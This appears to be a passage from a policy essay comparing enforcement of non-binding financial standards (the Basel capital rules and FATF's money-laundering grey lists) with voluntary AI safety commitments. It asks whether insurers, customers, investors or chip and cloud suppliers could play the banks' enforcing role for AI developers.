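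It may be too early to judge the AI declarations by their results. The Bletchley Declaration turned three in November 2026, and three years after Helsinki, Orlov was in a labour camp and the first review meeting had adopted none of its proposals. But the Soviet system changed slowly, so a promise from 1975 was still relevant in 1989. If the Bletchley Declaration also takes fourteen years to begin showing results, it will do so in 2037, when few of the models that worried governments in 2023 are likely to be in use.

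## Bank capital and money-laundering standards as a historical case

The Helsinki promises took more than a decade to show results and depended on governments that kept asking about them. Some non-binding financial standards have changed national laws much faster, partly because banks react when a country ignores the standards. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks should have, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, but neither body can make law.

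### Why committees set the rules for finance

Governments manage world trade through the World Trade Organization, a treaty organisation with binding rules and a procedure for disputes. In finance, they leave most of the work to committees of central bankers and other regulators, whose agreements have no legal force. Brummer (2010), in *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance*, finds this contrast puzzling.

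Part of the explanation is that a bank regulator usually cannot sign a treaty but can write rules for the banks it supervises. If regulators from a dozen countries agree on a text, each can issue it at home under its existing powers. They can also change the text when banks find a way around it, without asking a dozen parliaments to ratify the change.

Regulators choose soft law because it is convenient, but convenience doesn't explain why countries follow it. Brummer argues in *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* that reputation, markets and institutions make these standards more coercive than classical theories of international law predict. For instance, a regulator who breaks an agreement may get less help from colleagues in the next crisis, and investors may charge more to lend to banks in a country with weak rules. In *Making the Case for Soft Law*, a review of Brummer's book,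 Bratton (2012) accepts that reputation is a constraint but doubts its strength. He recalls managers who threw away a reputation built over decades once their incentives changed.

### How Basel standards become law

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners stand to lose before depositors and other lenders do. The Basel standards compare it with the bank's assets, after giving less weight to safer ones:

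capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans to companies, $100 million in mortgages and $50 million in government bonds. The first Basel accord, in 1988, gave such assets weights of 100, 50 and 0 percent. With $12 million of capital, the bank just meets the accord's minimum of 8 percent:

risk-weighted assets = 100 + 50 + 0 = $150 million

capital ratio = 12 ÷ 150 = 8%

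If it then loses $3 million on its company loans, it has $9 million of capital against $147 million of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 6.1 percent. It has to raise nearly $3 million from investors or lend less.

Banks dislike both options, so a country that lets its banks operate with less capital gives them an advantage over foreign rivals. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma of the two AI companies that skip their safety tests. American and British regulators avoided the problem in 1987 by agreeing on a standard between themselves. Other countries, including Japan, then had reason to fear that their banks would be shut out of London and New York if they did not meet it.

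The Basel Committee's members promise to put its standards into their own rules. In the United States, three agencies publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule. In the EU, the Parliament and member governments pass a law. Banks must then meet the capital minimum by law, although a country whose rule is weaker than the Basel standard has broken only its promise. *Financial Reform's Internationalism* (2016), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes how American agencies embraced this approach when they carried out the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

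More than 100 countries eventually said they followed the 1988 accord, although only twelve had helped to write it. Daniel Ho's *Compliance and International Soft Law* (2002) found that domestic political institutions helped to explain which countries adopted it. Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz's *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (2017) found that countries outside the committee had often adopted only parts of the much more complicated second version, and that those with more developed financial sectors had adopted more. This looks like selection again, since such countries had the most use for the standards and had the staff to apply them.

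### Rules that exist only on paper

Adopting a capital rule is much easier than enforcing it. In the example above, a lenient supervisor could let the bank pretend that its bad loans were still good. The bank would go on reporting a ratio of 8 percent, and the country would appear to comply.

After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and foreign investors pressed Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand to adopt international standards. In *Governing Finance* (2008), Andrew Walter found that governments often adopted the standards on paper while banks and companies carried on much as before, which he calls "mock compliance". He found it most likely where real compliance was expensive for the private sector and hard for outsiders to check. Both conditions apply to safety testing by AI companies, so a count of published safety frameworks may overstate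 how much companies have changed their behaviour.

Since 2012 the Basel Committee has sent teams of supervisors from other member countries to compare each member's rules with the Basel text. It then publishes a grade of compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In December 2014 it rated the United States largely compliant and the EU materially non-compliant. One reason for the EU's grade was an exemption for certain derivatives that banks trade with companies outside finance. The EU kept that exemption when it rewrote its capital rules in 2024.

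These reviews probably encourage members to correct smaller departures from the standards, sometimes before the final report appears. But they mostly assess the written rules, so they are poorly suited to catching mock compliance. The EU's experience also shows that a published failing grade from expert peers may change little if the party that receives it has a huge market and investors take little notice.

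### What happened when the United States wavered

The committee agreed on a third version, Basel III, after the 2008 crisis, and completed it in 2017. The last part limits how far banks can use their own models to make their assets look safer. Members were supposed to apply it from January 2022, but the deadline was moved to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

American regulators proposed their version of the Basel III rules in July 2023, and the banks campaigned hard against it. In March 2026 the regulators withdrew it and issued three new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). These would reduce the capital burden on American banks (Koyluoglu, *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders*, 2026), but they set no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

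Other members slowed down too. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the British rules by a year, to January 2027, and said it wanted to see what the United States would do. The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025, but that year it postponed the part on banks' trading for a second time, also to January 2027. Both were worried about putting their own banks at a disadvantage.

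Sceptics of soft law would expect this, because once the largest member hesitated, the others had more to lose by going first, and nobody could take the United States to court. But no large member has renounced the standards, and the earlier parts of Basel III remained in national law throughout. Large American banks' core capital ratios roughly doubled in the decade after 2008. It is hard to know how much of that the Basel Committee caused, because the crisis would have led American regulators to demand more capital anyway.

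### The money-laundering lists

The G7 created FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and FATF's members extended its work to terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) describes a secretariat of 65 people in Paris and 39 members that take part voluntarily. Nine regional bodies commit most of the world's other countries to the same standards.

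Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) explain that the standards consist of 40 recommendations on matters such as checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious payments. FATF also uses 11 "immediate outcomes" to judge whether a country's system works in practice. About once a decade, each country undergoes a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries review its laws, visit, and publish a grade for each recommendation and outcome.

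A country with too many failing grades gets some time to improve. If it does too little, FATF puts it on a public list, which it updates three times a year. Countries on the milder "grey list" have, according to FATF (2026), committed to fix their weaknesses within an agreed time. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries in June, including Kenya, Kuwait, Monaco and Vietnam. In October FATF took Monaco and three others off the list and warned Vietnam about slow reform, as Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

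The harsher "blacklist" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two and to make banks examine dealings with Myanmar more closely (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

FATF does not ask banks to do anything extra about countries on the grey list. However, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms licensed by the Commission to take the list into account, and the American authorities told banks in October to consider it when they review their policies.

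Banks have good reason to pay attention to the grey list, because regulators fine them for failing to check their customers. In a UCLA Burkle Center talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse put such fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks must examine risky customers more closely, but nobody has defined exactly what a risky country is. The grey list gives them a convenient way to identify one, and it fits easily into their risk models.

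When FATF lists a country, foreign banks delay payments to and from it, charge more for them, or stop doing business there. Local banks lose money and press their government to pass the laws FATF wants. Morse calls this "unofficial market enforcement". In the Philippines, listing had little effect at first, but lending by foreign banks fell sharply when FATF threatened a more serious listing. Companies that transfer migrants' earnings home then joined the campaign for a new law.

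### Whether the lists changed laws

In 2001, fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. About 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, the year before FATF began its current listing system, and more than 100 did in 2015. Morse found that almost all listed countries adopted a strong law within five years of listing, compared with about a quarter of countries that FATF had not listed.

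Selection doesn't easily explain a gap of about 75 percentage points. FATF lists countries with poor laws, not countries already about to comply, and none of the countries it later listed had a strong law in 2009. Germany and Brazil, which stayed off the list, were slower to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

It is less clear that banks were responsible. A country on the grey list also commits to a detailed plan and reports its progress to FATF, which might by itself be enough to speed up a law. FATF also pressed some governments directly, and threatened to suspend Turkey's membership. Morse's best evidence for the role of banks is that countries where cross-border banking mattered most were the quickest to comply.

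### What listing does to a country's finances

If market pressure works as Morse describes, money should stop flowing into listed countries. Kida and Paetzold tested this in an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017, and their main estimate covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed.

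Money also leaves a country when its economy weakens or when American interest rates rise, so Kida and Paetzold had to separate listing from other causes. They started with 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression, and used a machine-learning method called lasso to choose among them. Lasso picks the coefficients β that minimise

average squared error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|)

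The second term is a penalty for complexity. The larger λ is, the more coefficients lasso sets to zero, which drops those variables from the model. Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find the variables that best predicted capital flows and once to find those that best predicted listing. They then put both sets and listing into an ordinary regression. Without the second run, they might have dropped a variable that had only a modest effect on capital flows but was strongly correlated with listing, and wrongly attributed its effect to listing.

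They estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. They measured both quarterly, so a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion would receive about $1.9 billion less in each quarter of the period they examined, from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it.

The estimate falls to 4.8 percent if the period covers only one quarter on either side. A longer period gives investors time to react, but the estimate then includes more of the effects of a country's other troubles. Only 0.7 percent of the observations involved a listing, so the result depends on rather few cases.

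Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in the Inter-American Development Bank paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found smaller effects. They used similar methods and also checked whether inflows changed abruptly on the date FATF published its decision, since other causes are unlikely to change on exactly that day. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percent of quarterly GDP at that date. After FATF removed a country from the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, perhaps because banks take longer to rebuild relationships than to end them.

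| Study | What it measured | Estimated effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) | Lending by foreign banks, 2010–15 | 15–16 percent lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows, 2000–17 | 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP lower |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | 1.3–2.6 percent of quarterly GDP lower |

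Other results are weaker. When researchers reran Morse's analysis with 2,680 observations instead of 656, the fall in bank lending shrank to less than 3 percent and could have been due to chance. They found no consistent fall in foreign investment or World Bank aid either. Banks consult many other lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers, so FATF's list may add little to what they know.

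The newer estimates of a modest fall in inflows seem the most believable because they rely on precise dates, but the question is not settled. Even if the list did little financial harm, it could change laws as long as governments believed the harm was greater. This pressure takes little effort to apply, though it might fade if governments learned that the harm was small.

### Whether the new laws reduced crime

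Nobody has shown that the laws reduced money laundering. Criminals do not report what they launder, and Morse says there is no good data on it. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that nearly every country has adopted FATF's standards, but countries can adopt standards without enforcing them. FATF's grades were a poor guide to how firms behaved in the experiment with anonymous shell companies. Much of the legal change may therefore be mock compliance.

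Terrorist attacks are easier to count, but the evidence is mixed. Morse reports that attacks become fewer and less deadly after a country passes a comprehensive law on terrorist financing, though she accepts that governments may take other measures against terrorism at the same time. In *Greylisted and Red Flags*, the consultancy Insight Threat Intelligence found that terrorism was still rising three years after a country's listing. Neither finding is strong evidence of what the laws or listings caused, since terrorism itself affects which countries pass these laws and which ones FATF lists.

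The downsides are easier to see. Morse cites estimates that financial institutions in the United States and Canada spend more than $30 billion on compliance. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have only one, which can charge more, and for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. FATF is only one cause of this. It never ordered banks to cut off whole countries and has urged them not to, but it has no power to make them return.

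### Who could do the banks' job for AI

FATF's standards are not legally binding, but they are hard for countries to ignore. Experts from other countries check each country's performance and publish a simple verdict, and banks that control access to the New York and London financial markets then act on it. The Basel assessments are also carried out by experts and published, but they don't prompt banks and investors to react, and the EU could ignore its grade without serious consequences.

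AI has no official list of developers or countries that fall short. Companies that filed Hiroshima reports objected even to a sample ranking, and private scorecards disagree, for instance about whether Meta or Google DeepMind has the better safety policy. A bank can quickly check whether a country is on the grey list, but an insurer that wanted to know which AI developers had kept their promises would have to do its own research.

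Customers could refuse to buy from careless developers, and some already set conditions. Japan's government requires tests, and Microsoft asks some suppliers of AI for sensitive uses to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard on managing AI. These conditions may affect how suppliers document and test their products. But most buyers care whether a product works for them, and have little reason to pay more for one whose developer has planned for a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

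Insurers have a stronger interest in safety because they pay when something goes wrong. In 2025, a few began covering AI failures for companies that passed an audit. Others asked American regulators to let them exclude AI losses from ordinary policies, much as a bank might leave a whole country instead of telling good customers from bad ones. Insurance also suits frequent, moderate losses better than the rare disasters that worried governments at Bletchley, because such a disaster could bankrupt the insurer.

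Shareholders have asked questions but seldom won votes. A proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines failed at the company's 2024 annual meeting, with 37.5 percent of votes in favour. Investors who expect the winner of the AI race to earn enormous profits may also want a company to move quickly.

Suppliers of chips and cloud computing most resemble the big banks, because there are few of them and frontier developers cannot work without them. They can cut off a customer. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after a newspaper reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. But Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service, not an international declaration. Chip and cloud companies also earn a great deal from AI developers and own shares in several of them, so they would lose money by policing those developers.

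xAI provides an informal test, since it had one of the worst records on the Seoul commitments. It released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with it worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 it raised $20 billion from investors that included Nvidia, its main supplier of chips. Some customers or investors may have stayed away, but the company did not lack for either.

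Regulators may fine banks that do not know their customers, which gives banks a reason to act on FATF's list that these companies lack. The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024, in a draft rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training powerful AI models. The rule was still not final when President Biden left office a year later. Even under that rule, the government would only have learned who was training large models, and cloud companies could have kept selling to a developer that had broken all its Seoul commitments.
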